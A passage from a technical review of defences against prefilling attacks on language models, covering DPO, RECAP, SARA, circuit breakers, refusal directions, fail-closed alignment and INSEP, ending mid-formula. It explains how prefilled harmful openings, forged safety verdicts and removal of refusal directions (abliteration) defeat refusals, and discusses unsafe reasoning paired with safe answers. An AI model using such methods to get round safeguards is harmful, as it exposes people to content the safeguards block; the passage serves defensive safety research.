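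DPO scales every update by a fraction that starts at 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, if the harmful reply becomes a million times less likely while the refusal stays exactly as likely as before, the fraction drops to about 0.001 and DPO nearly stops training. A millionfold drop is not much for a reply of several hundred tokens, since the reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. DOOR does not scale its refusal term by such a fraction, so the term keeps its full weight throughout.

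Measurements on the trained models are consistent with this. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of a refusal an even lower probability than the original model did.

The derivation treats a whole reply as a single choice and leaves out harmful openings, so it explains why DPO is slow to learn refusals in general. DPO's particular weakness to prefills probably has another cause too. DPO scores the harmful reply as a whole, and the easiest way to make that reply unlikely is to make its first few tokens unlikely, but a prefill supplies those tokens. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that DPO and NPO changed the models' predictions mainly at the first few tokens, whereas supervised fine-tuning on recovery examples changed them more evenly along the reply.

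They also trained models using each loss, with and without harmful openings in the data. Each loss worked much better with the openings, but DPO gained less from them than supervised fine-tuning did. Without them, models tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill grew longer. On this evidence, a developer who aligns a model with DPO should also train it on recovery examples with an ordinary supervised loss, rather than rely on the preference loss to teach recovery.

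### Weighting the words where the reply turns

When a refusal follows a harmful opening, a word such as "cannot" does most of the work of turning the reply. W-DOOR therefore multiplies the loss on each refusal token $r_t$ by a weight:

$$w_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(r_t \mid x, h_{\le k}, r_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_t \mid x, h_{\le k}, r_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Ideally $\pi^*$ would be a perfectly safe model, but Zhao and colleagues used a DPO-trained model as a stand-in. They set $\tau$ to 5, so a token that is 32 times as probable under the stand-in as under the reference model gets a weight of 2, and a token equally probable under both gets a weight of 1.

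DPO can provide useful guidance even though it learns refusals badly, because the weights only have to emphasise the right words. They did so, with some noise, when the data included harmful openings. Without the openings, most of the emphasis fell on words unrelated to refusing.

The weighted version, W-DOOR, lowered the success rate on Llama from 5.5% to 3.4%, and other ways of calculating the weights worked about as well. Zhao and colleagues think it helps to give less weight to unimportant words in the refusal, since harmful replies contain many of the same words and raising their probability interferes with unlearning. But W-DOOR also applies the unlearning term to each token separately, whereas DOOR applies it to the whole reply. That change alone would stop the model from satisfying the term by changing only the first tokens, so the gain may not come from the weights.

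W-DOOR also did best against attacks spread over several turns. On Llama, these attacks succeeded 44.7% of the time after W-DOOR and 51.1% after recovery training, a difference of only six of the 94 test conversations. W-DOOR also led to somewhat more refusals of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the random cut-offs cause this, because they sometimes fall before the opening has become harmful and so teach the model to refuse after innocent words.

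All of these models were trained and tested on openings cut from harmful replies. *INSEP* (2026), a defence against abliteration that also trains on prefills, uses a more varied pool of 86 affirmative openings. They range from formal phrases to terse ones, and some are numbered steps, headings or the start of a block of code. Each harmful request gets a new random opening at every training step, and a separate set of openings is kept for testing. The variety should matter, given how much success rates differed between kinds of prefill in the survey by Struppek and colleagues.

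### Training on prefilled reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, an attacker can also prefill the start of its chain of thought. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, measured how much this affects the safety of the final answer. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had other models continue it. The safety score is the share of 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests for which GPT-4o judged the final answer safe.

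The models largely followed the reasoning they were given, whether it was safe or unsafe. With the unsafe reasoning, the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 72.2 to 35.1. The score of Qwen3-4B, a newer model with a different training recipe, fell from 95.2 to 76.7. Reasoning from the safest of the five could also help weaker models, and it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 35.9 to 63.6.

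The cause resembles the gap in RLHF. Reinforcement learning usually rewards these models for a correct final answer to reasoning that they began themselves, so they get little practice at rejecting a bad start. Peng and colleagues propose RECAP (robust safety alignment via counter-aligned prefilling), which gives the model bad starts during training. For a harmful request, the prefill is unsafe reasoning from a weakly aligned model. For a harmless request, it is over-cautious reasoning from a model that they fine-tuned on safety data alone so that it refuses too much. In both cases, the model gets a low reward if it continues in the same direction.

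Nobody writes the recovery for the model to imitate. Instead, the model samples a group of continuations from the same prefill, and a reward $R_i$ scores the final answer of each. Training then compares every continuation with its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose that one continuation out of four recovers and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The successful one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the rest get about −0.58. If $o_i$ is the whole output, including a prefill of $\ell$ tokens, the training maximises

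$$\frac{1}{\sum_i (|o_i| - \ell)} \sum_i \sum_{t > \ell} \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})} \, \hat{A}_i$$

apart from a cap on the size of each change. The old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that produced the samples. The inner sum starts after the prefill, so the model gets neither credit nor blame for words it did not write.

The underlying algorithm, DAPO, discards a request when its continuations all fail or all succeed, because there is then no difference in outcome to learn from. So, unlike supervised training on recovery examples, DAPO can reinforce recovery only if the model already recovers by itself at least occasionally.

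Peng and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They added prefills of up to 500 words to half of the safety-related requests and to none of the mathematics. The fairest comparison is with DAPO on the same data without prefills:

| Model and test | Original | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no prefill | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
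| Llama 8B, unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Qwen 14B, no prefill | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen 14B, unsafe reasoning prefilled | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |

DAPO and RECAP give almost the same results without a prefill. Under a prefilling attack, about one answer in five is unsafe after DAPO, compared with one or two in a hundred after RECAP. The test and training prefills came from different models, though both were in the Qwen family. Qwen3-4B also scored 99.7 whether it was trained on reasoning from a Qwen or a Llama model, so the recovery does not depend on one model's style.

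Adding prefills to every request worked less well than adding them to half, apparently because the model then had no practice at starting safe reasoning by itself. This supports Qi and colleagues' decision to leave half of their refusals without a harmful opening. Safety improved as prefills lengthened to 500 words but declined at 700. When Peng and colleagues prefilled harmful requests with safe reasoning, the result was worse than with no prefills, since the model could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given.

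That last result suggests that RECAP may also allow a shortcut. Its training prefills always steer towards the wrong response, so a model could earn the reward by contradicting any prefill it is given. High scores on unsafe prefills are therefore not enough to show good judgement. The model must still judge requests that come without a prefill, which limits how much it can rely on the shortcut.

RECAP also helped against requests hidden in programming tasks, where *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* had found no benefit from training on harmful openings. On three versions of such an attack, the Llama model scored between 52 and 63 after DAPO and between 79 and 85 after RECAP. A reasoning model can spend longer working out what the code is for, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and training.

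Peng and colleagues then tried two stronger attacks. In one, they replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning and had the model write only the answer. RECAP scored 98.1 on Llama and 96.5 on Qwen, compared with 70.3 and 73.5 for DAPO. In the other, they let the model recover, then told it to start again and reinserted the unsafe reasoning. After three rounds, RECAP still scored 97.4, while DAPO scored 69.7.

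These figures are hard to reconcile with *Self-ReSET*, which reported a score of 40.7 for a RECAP-trained Llama model of the same size when all of the reasoning was unsafe. Differences in the prefilled reasoning, the judge or the retraining could each explain part of the gap. Until someone runs both tests on the same model, the near-perfect scores are best read as results for one kind of unsafe reasoning.

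### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

Peng and colleagues scored only the final answer. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) also examined the reasoning in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They use the term "deceptive safety alignment" for any output whose reasoning and answer disagree about safety. Their measure detects only this disagreement, not whether the model intends to deceive.

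One automated judge looks for a sentence in the reasoning that recognises the harm and uses this as a ground to refuse, stop or redirect. Another judges the safety of the reasoning as a whole and of the answer. The reasoning counts as safe if it passes either test. Zhou and colleagues also designed their own method, SARA (safety-aware reasoning alignment), which uses RECAP's two kinds of prefill on half of its data but rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. The table gives results on StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning prefilled:

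| Model | Training | Reasoning recognises the harm | Answer is safe | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% |
| | RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| | SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen2-14B | None | 32.9% | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| | RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| | SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 84.7% |

After RECAP, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning and answer differed in safety on 29.1% of requests, and only 0.6% of its answers were unsafe, so it reasoned unsafely but answered safely on at least 28% of requests. A provider that hides the reasoning could accept this, but it is a serious gap for open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read. The gap arises because RECAP's reward depends only on the answer.

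For harmful requests, SARA's reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{cot}} \left(1 - \frac{k^*}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{ans}}$$

Here $R_{\text{cot}}$ and $R_{\text{ans}}$ are safety scores from 0 to 1 for the reasoning and the answer, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k^*$ is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm. If the fifth of twenty sentences is the first to recognise the harm, the bracket equals 0.8. If none does, it equals 0. The model also earns a reward for not refusing harmless requests.

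The judge that finds these sentences during training also scored the results, so the model might only have learned to write text that this judge scores well. Zhou and colleagues checked the smaller model with two other judges and found that SARA led RECAP by 15.3 and 18.2 percentage points, close to the original 17.3. SARA's answers are slightly less safe, however, and at least 12% of the smaller model's outputs still combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer.

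The most informative experiment on prefilling removed the prefills from training and changed nothing else. On the 14-billion-parameter model, RECAP's share of safe answers under attack fell from 99.0% to 92.7%, and the share of reasoning that recognised the harm fell from 70.9% to 53.7%. On the newer 8-billion-parameter model, answers were safe 99.8% of the time after training without prefills and 99.4% after training with them, so ordinary reinforcement learning was enough for that model, at least for the answers.

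This is a much smaller benefit than Peng and colleagues found. The 8-billion-parameter model was already fairly robust, and the prefills were shorter, with about 100 generated tokens after a fixed opening. The test should have favoured training on prefills, because Zhou and colleagues generated the training and test prefills the same way. Whether a reasoning model needs this kind of training therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model.

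On ordinary harmful requests, with no attack, adding prefills to SARA's training also lowered the share of reasoning in which the model recognised the harm, from 89.0% to 72.8% on the smaller model and from 90.2% to 80.4% on the larger one. Neither RECAP nor SARA did well against H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's reasoning about safety. The smaller model's answers were safe 50% of the time after RECAP and 52% after SARA, up from 16%.

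### Safety checks learned during pretraining

RECAP and SARA are applied to finished models. Safety reflection pretraining, developed by Li and colleagues, instead inserts regular safety verdicts into the pretraining text. They also tried adding the verdicts at different stages, which let them measure what pretraining contributes. The table shows how their 1.7-billion-parameter models responded to prefilled harmful requests. Some replies may neither refuse nor comply. For example, small models often drift into nonsense.

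| Verdicts added during | Did not refuse | Complied harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 91.9% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 91.1% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.2% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 10.9% | 7.5% |

Pretraining on verdicts has no effect unless the later fine-tuning data also contain them. Fine-tuning on verdicts achieves most of the reduction, and pretraining on them more than halves what remains. Pretraining helps partly because it makes models better at recognising harm. In a separate classification test, models trained on verdicts in both stages identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for models trained on them only in fine-tuning.

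The fine-tuning data also included recovery examples like those Qi and colleagues had built. The description of the data suggests that the model without verdicts was trained on them too. If so, they helped little, since that model complied with 64% of the requests. It may not have retained what it learned from them because they were a small part of a large general collection, whereas in the original experiment they were a large part of a short training run.

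How often the model checks itself also matters. In a smaller experiment with 360-million-parameter models, the rate of harmful compliance was 21.2% with a verdict at least every 100 words, 27.0% at 200 words and 39.4% at 300, but 33.0% at 1,000. Frequent checks also limit how much harmful text a model can write if it stops only at the next verdict.

An attacker who knows about the checks could prefill a forged verdict that the text is safe. Li and colleagues tried this in an artificial world of invented drugs and symptoms, where they controlled everything a small model learned. The forged verdict succeeded on 7.6% of harmful questions when the model had seen verdicts since pretraining, and on 44.2% when it had seen them only in fine-tuning. On harder questions that required two steps of inference, the rates were 16.8% and 64.2%. The forged verdict worked better than an ordinary opening word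 in every case, so it would be the natural next test for the larger models.

The tests on those larger models used prefills of only 20 characters, or a few words. That is enough to defeat shallow alignment, as the 64.2% figure shows, but the tests don't cover what happens when an attacker supplies a whole paragraph.

### How protection fades as the prefill grows

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, varied the length directly. Their defence uses shallow alignment instead of trying to deepen it. Before each reply, the model assesses what the user wants and writes down a decision to comply or refuse, and the reply follows from that decision. In the method's simplest form, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation. Ma and colleagues designed the method for attacks spread over several turns, in which the attacker controls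 only the user's messages.

For the depth test, they dropped that assumption. They gave the model a decision to refuse, prefilled the first $k$ tokens of a genuinely harmful reply after it, and let the model continue. They tested 104 attacks this way and used GPT-5-mini to judge the replies. With $k = 0$, the decision alone made every reply safe, even from models that had the instructions but no training.

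Prefilling a few harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety, and adding more made little difference. Qi and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in Llama-2. After training, Llama-3.1-8B stayed mostly safe with short prefills and gradually became less safe as they grew longer. Training helped Qwen3-8B only slightly, and not at all with longer prefills.

None of this training included harmful openings, so any depth Llama gained was a by-product of learning to make good decisions and act on them. Ma and colleagues do not explain why Qwen gained less. This may be because Qwen3 also reasons before it writes the decision, so more of the training affected the reasoning and less affected the reply.

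Against attacks over several turns, the same kind of training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen. Qwen was slightly safer than Llama by that average, but much more exposed to a prefill. This counts against Zhao and colleagues' view that resistance to prefilling reliably measures general robustness.

Llama models do not have a general advantage either. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used compliant openings of 5 to 25 tokens to test another defence that does not train on prefills. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama3-8B it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. Other safety training makes only some models resistant to prefills, so a developer who needs that resistance has to test for it and may have to train on harmful openings directly.

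## Training that strengthens refusal inside the network

The defences described so far mostly train the model to write different words after a harmful opening. Other defences train on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. If these methods strengthen refusal in general, they might also stop prefilling attacks without training on prefills.

### Refusal directions

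For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, usually a few thousand long. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it. The list's value at a given layer is the token's activation, a vector $a$. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, so an activation lies further along a concept's direction when that concept is present.

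Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations just after the end of the request, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$u = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{harmless}]$$

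This gives a candidate for every layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal. Adding $u$ to the activations for a harmless request should make the model refuse. Removing the direction from the activations for a harmful request should make it comply. If $\hat{u}$ is $u$ scaled to length 1, the removal is

$$a' = a - \hat{u}(\hat{u}^\top a)$$

For example, removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from an activation of $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. In every model, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that passed both tests. Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write along $\hat{u}$.

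Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. Still, removing one direction is often enough to disable refusal, whatever else the model has learned, and this is what matters for the defences.

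### Practising refusal with the direction removed

Several attacks that rewrite the request seem to work by weakening the model's activation along the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found this for four such attacks on three models. When they restored the activation along this direction while the model ran, the attacks mostly stopped working.

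Their defence, refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), makes the model practise under that condition. For a share $p$ of the harmful requests, it removes the refusal direction while the model reads the request, and it still trains the model to refuse:

$$-p \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x;\ \hat{u} \text{ removed}) - (1-p) \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)$$

As before, $x$ is the request and $r$ is the refusal. A separate loss on harmless conversations preserves ordinary behaviour. Training changes the refusal direction, so Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4% when the attacker removed the direction, and from 29.9% to 11.5% for PAIR, an attack that rephrases the request.

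The ReFAT paper did not test prefilling, and the method would probably help little against it. ReFAT prepares the model for harmful requests that look harmless inside the network, but a prefill does not make them look that way. According to *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model under a prefilling attack represents the request as harmful just as strongly as it does when it refuses.

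Later tests in *INSEP*, by Ivan Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan Chase, gave worse results. A classifier gave each reply a harm score between 0 and 1. Averaged over eight models, harm under prefilling was 0.339 without a defence and 0.503 after ReFAT, so the training had made the models easier to attack. This result needs some caution, because ReFAT also raised harm when the refusal direction was simply removed, which is the attack it was designed to resist. Either the method is sensitive to its settings or the reimplementation was poor. Zachary Coalson and Sanghyun Hong, who developed fail-closed alignment, also left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

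*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with a method called DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions, including positions in the reply. It also trains on recovery examples with 20 to 25 harmful tokens. The paper reports that DeepRefusal lowered attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, and that it resisted prefilling. Because the method combines both kinds of training, we can't tell from the overall figure which of them protects against prefills.

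### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers take the opposite approach. Instead of protecting the signal that leads to refusal, they disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its activations with those of the model in training. On harmful text, the loss is

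$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(a_{\text{orig}}, a_{\text{new}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the new activations away from the old ones until the two are at right angles, and no further. A second loss, on harmless conversations and ordinary refusals, keeps the activations close to the original ones. The first loss has all the weight at the start of training, and the two have equal weight by the end.

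When an aligned model processes a harmful request, its activations already lead toward a refusal, so they are not the ones that produce harmful replies. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and trained on the harmful replies alone. During this training, the model processes harmful text in its own turn, as it does during a prefilling attack.

In the original tests, circuit breaking cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral-7B and from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3-8B. Against a Mistral model trained instead to resist optimised suffixes, prefilling still succeeded 46.9% of the time. In one prefilled reply that Zou and colleagues examined on Llama-3-8B, the activations began to diverge while the model was reading the prefill, before it had written anything. However, Xie and colleagues point out that once the circuit breaker is triggered, the model tends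 to produce gibberish instead of a clear refusal.

Later tests of circuit breakers were less favourable. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) broke the defended models every time with an attack that alters the input's numerical representation. Few real attackers could do this through a hosted service, and the result is little evidence about prefills, but it showed that the first evaluation had been too optimistic. Brugere and colleagues tested prefilling on eight models and found that circuit breakers roughly halved the average harm score, from 0.339 to 0.161.

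On Qwen2.5-7B, however, circuit breakers had almost no effect: the model scored 0.098 with them and 0.101 without. The default settings seem to have been wrong for that model. A search over 100 configurations found one that lowered the score to 0.013 while keeping the model's answers coherent. So circuit breakers can work well against prefills, but developers can't assume that settings chosen for one model will suit another.

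### Fail-closed alignment

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to withstand the loss of one refusal direction at a time. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong argue that a model should have several independent ways to refuse, so that an attack has to disable all of them. The term "fail-closed" comes from safety engineering, where it describes a system that a partial breakdown leaves in a safe state.

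Their method repeats three steps, usually for ten rounds:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference between average activations and then adjusts the direction until adding it causes refusal and removing it prevents refusal.
2. Build an operation that removes this direction together with all those found in earlier rounds. If the columns of $Q_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first $j$ directions, the operation is $a' = a - Q_j Q_j^\top a$.
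3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while this operation is active at every layer and token position. On harmless requests the operation is off, and the loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

Because the earlier directions are unavailable in the third step, the model has to learn another way to refuse. The next round finds and removes that one too. The training set has 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones. For most of the models tested, the original model generates all the replies. At the end, Coalson and Hong keep the version that best resists attacks on a small validation set.

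To check that the directions were independent, the researchers removed all ten from the trained Llama3-8B at once. Attack success rose from 0% to only 1%, compared with 97% in a model trained by removing only the latest direction in each round. The last five directions were barely active on harmful requests, so the later rounds may have taught the model a form of refusal that no single direction describes.

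The method was designed to resist attacks that change the request. Across five models and six such attacks, it reduced the average success rate from about 28% to 1.6%.

### Protection that never saw a prefill

Coalson and Hong regard prefilling as a different kind of threat and tested it as a side experiment. Their training cut the average success rate of short compliant prefills by more than half, to 21.7%, but the rate on Llama3-8B stayed above 80%.

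The models differ sharply, and the average without Llama3-8B is about 6%. Both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5%, and longer prefills did not noticeably weaken them. On those three models, training without prefills gave protection comparable to training on recovery examples, at least against short openings with no harmful detail.

Fail-closed alignment otherwise worked best on Llama3-8B. Request-based attacks succeeded against it 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five models, and it was the model that kept refusing with ten directions removed. A model can therefore have many independent ways to refuse and still use none of them once its reply has begun with agreement. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also describes refusal as spread redundantly through the network but fragile at the start of the reply.

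The gap can remain because, as in ordinary refusal training, the model never starts from the middle of a compliant reply. Removing directions makes the task harder but doesn't change this. Coalson and Hong do not explain why the new ways of refusing carried over to such replies on Gemma and Qwen but not on Llama3. They conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefills.

They also trained models on recovery examples and with DeepRefusal for their main comparison, but left these models out of the prefilling test. The test therefore can't show whether fail-closed alignment does better or worse than training on prefills directly.

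### INSEP and its prefill term

INSEP, short for inseparability, defends against abliteration by attacking the measurement that abliteration depends on. To find the refusal direction, an attacker needs the activations for harmful and harmless requests to have different averages. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups overlap along that direction. If $q = \hat{u}^\top a$ is an activation's position along the direction, the separability at one layer is

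$$s = \frac{(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[q])^2}{\text{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[q] + \text{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[q]}$$

Suppose each group has a variance of 1. If the averages are 4 apart, $s$ is 8. If training brings them to 0.5 apart, $s$ drops to 0.125, and an attacker who compares averages finds little to remove. At each step, the method trains on the requests in the batch that are easiest to tell apart.

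The model must still distinguish harmful from harmless requests somewhere, or it could not refuse selectively. Brugere and colleagues confirmed this on Llama-3.2-1B. After training, position along the refusal direction predicted whether a request was harmful no better than chance, but another direction still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Removing this second direction did not disable refusal.

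None of this concerns prefills, so INSEP handles them with a separate term. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_s \frac{s}{s_0} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}$$

Here $s_0$ is the separability before training, $\mathcal{R}$ rewards the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and $\mathcal{C}$ rewards its answers to harmless ones. The prefill term $\mathcal{P}$ is the loss for recovery examples, with one of the 86 affirmative openings described earlier in place of the harmful text. With 64 requests per step and 150 steps, the model sees about 9,600 request-opening pairs, so each opening appears about 110 times with varying requests. Testing on a separate set of openings should stop the model from passing by memorising phrases. However, both sets contain only expressions of agreement, and neither covers an attacker who supplies a long stretch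 of harmful instructions.

Across the eight models, INSEP lowered average harm under prefilling from 0.339 to 0.036.

### Whether the gain comes from the objective or the data

Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the loss switched off, which comes close to separating the two explanations. These are average harm scores over three training runs, with the undefended model for comparison:

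| Training | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.801 |
| Full INSEP | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| Without the prefill term | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| Without the separability term | 0.010 | 0.381 |
| Without the separability term, requests picked at random | 0.009 | 0.430 |

The internal separability objective had no visible benefit against prefilling, and the model resisted prefills slightly better when trained without it. Dropping the prefill term nearly tripled the harm, though it stayed below the undefended model's level. Some of the remaining protection could come from the ordinary refusal loss and some from the separability term. No run removed both the prefill and separability terms, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

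The second column is more surprising. The prefill term only adds text to the training data, but harm after removing the refusal direction was five times as high without it. Coalson and Hong found a similar effect. On four models, removing the direction worked about 75% of the time without a defence and about 12% of the time after training on recovery examples. DeepRefusal, which trains models against that attack, also reduced the success rate to about 12%, and fail-closed alignment reduced it to 2.5%. The recovery-trained models also refused many harmless requests, which probably explains part of their low rate. But learning to refuse after a response has begun seems to make refusal less dependent on a single direction.

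To test whether the prefill term works outside INSEP, Brugere and colleagues added it to ReFAT on the same Qwen model. Harm under prefilling fell from 0.532 to 0.199. The term reversed most of the increase that ReFAT had caused, but harm was still about twice as high as with no defence.

ReFAT was the only rival method with reported results both with and without the term. Another rival, ART, is a defence against abliteration that already trains on harmful openings, but its harm score was 0.302, three times that of the undefended model. In a search for better settings, ART's top three configurations scored 0.031, 0.478 and 0.677. Training on prefills therefore doesn't guarantee a low harm score, because the other parts of the loss can cancel their effect.

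Latent adversarial training (LAT) had the lowest average harm score against prefilling, 0.003, although its objective has no prefill term. LAT searches for the disturbance to the model's activations that makes a harmful reply most likely, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. One model scored low because it refused almost everything, but OLMo-2-1B scored 0.001 while still answering 88% of harmless requests. An objective applied to the activations can evidently protect against prefills, though LAT still needs harmful replies during training to calculate the disturbance.

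Circuit breakers also train on harmful replies, and INSEP trains on the compliant openings that precede them. ReFAT and fail-closed alignment train only on refusals that begin at the first word, and they are the two methods that left some models very vulnerable. This suggests that the protection comes mainly from the training data rather than the internal objective, but the comparison covers only a handful of methods, which differ in many other ways.

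The direct evidence also comes from a poor test case. Qwen2.5-7B had a harm score of only 0.101 before any defence, so neither part of the loss could lower it much. Llama3-8B after fail-closed alignment would be a much better test, because it has already had the internal training and more than four in five prefilling attacks still succeed against it. Adding INSEP's prefill term to its training would show how much of the remaining weakness the data alone can remove.

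## What attention to the prefill does inside the model

A few prefilled words could steer a whole reply in two ways. The model might keep attending to the prefill at every step, or the prefill might determine only the first word or two that the model writes, after which the model continues from its own text. A training penalty on attention to the prefill can only help if that attention helps steer the reply.

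Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, tested this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Kwon gave small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful requests from AdvBench with a short affirmative prefill. Kwon then changed or removed parts of the computation while the model ran and checked whether the model refused again.

### Why the reading of the request cannot change

A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) describes the mask that enforces this, which adds $-\infty$ to the attention score of every later token and so gives those tokens a weight of zero. The request comes before the prefill, so the activations at the request's tokens are identical with and without the attack.

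This follows from the architecture, but finding out whether the model recognises the harm in the first place takes an experiment. Kwon trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activation at the last token of each request. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B scored the harmful one higher 99.6% of the time. The model refused all 100 harmful test requests without a prefill and 3 with one. The harmful requests it complied with scored about 0.975 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

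When the prefill is weak, recognising harm still has some effect on whether the model refuses. After a non-committal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the rest. The probe's score predicted moderately well which requests it would refuse. Between 63% and 72% of the time, a refused request scored higher than one the model complied with, where chance is 50%. A strong prefill seems to outweigh the same signal, though 70 requests are too few to be sure.

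A prefill can't affect a monitor that reads only the request, because the prefill comes after the request. Kwon's probe detected every attacked request without flagging any ordinary instruction, but it averaged only 0.49 on unsafe requests worded differently from its training data. Many providers already run separate classifiers on incoming requests, and prefills can't affect those either.

### Where in the reply refusal fails

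To locate the failure, Kwon added the harm direction, which the probe relies on, at chosen positions in the reply. The 22-token window contained the prefill and the first 18 generated tokens, so its first half covered the prefill and about seven generated tokens.

| Where the harm direction was added | Strength | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3% |
| Whole window | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
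| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| Whole window | 0.5 | 0% |

Adding the direction to the first half of the window restored as many refusals as adding it to the whole window, while adding it to the second half restored almost none, even at double strength. Adding it to a single token at the start of the reply restored only 9% of refusals. Shallow alignment therefore seems to involve a short stretch of text and not just one word.

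The intervention had to include the prefill's own positions to work. When Kwon added the direction only at generated tokens, the model refused at most 3% of the time. The prefill's length and wording also mattered. With the prefill positions included, the intervention restored refusal 86% of the time after a one-word opening, but no more than 12% of the time after a longer one that promised detailed instructions.

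Experiments like these can mislead because almost any large disturbance to a model's activations may stop it from continuing its current sentence. Replacing the activation at the start of the reply restored refusal every time, whether the replacement was the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. The evidence for the harm direction is stronger. In the main test, it restored refusal on 48% of requests, compared with 14% for random directions of equal size, so up to about a third of its effect comes from disturbance alone.

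A more specific intervention worked better. Kwon took the model's average activations early in replies where it refused, subtracted its average activations under attack, and added the difference to its activations during new attacks. Over the first half of the window, this raised refusals to 74% on requests not used to calculate the averages, while a random vector of the same size gave 0%. On Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, refusals rose to 69%. Refusals of harmless requests with the same prefill rose only from 12% to 18%.

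### Removing the links to the prefill

The early part of the reply clearly matters, but these results don't show whether the model keeps attending to the prefill. To test this, Kwon used attention knockout, which blocks chosen attention links while the model runs. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so if blocking a link changes the output, the model was using information that came through it. Geva and colleagues introduced the technique to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject of a factual statement in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

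If $s_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$, the attention weight is

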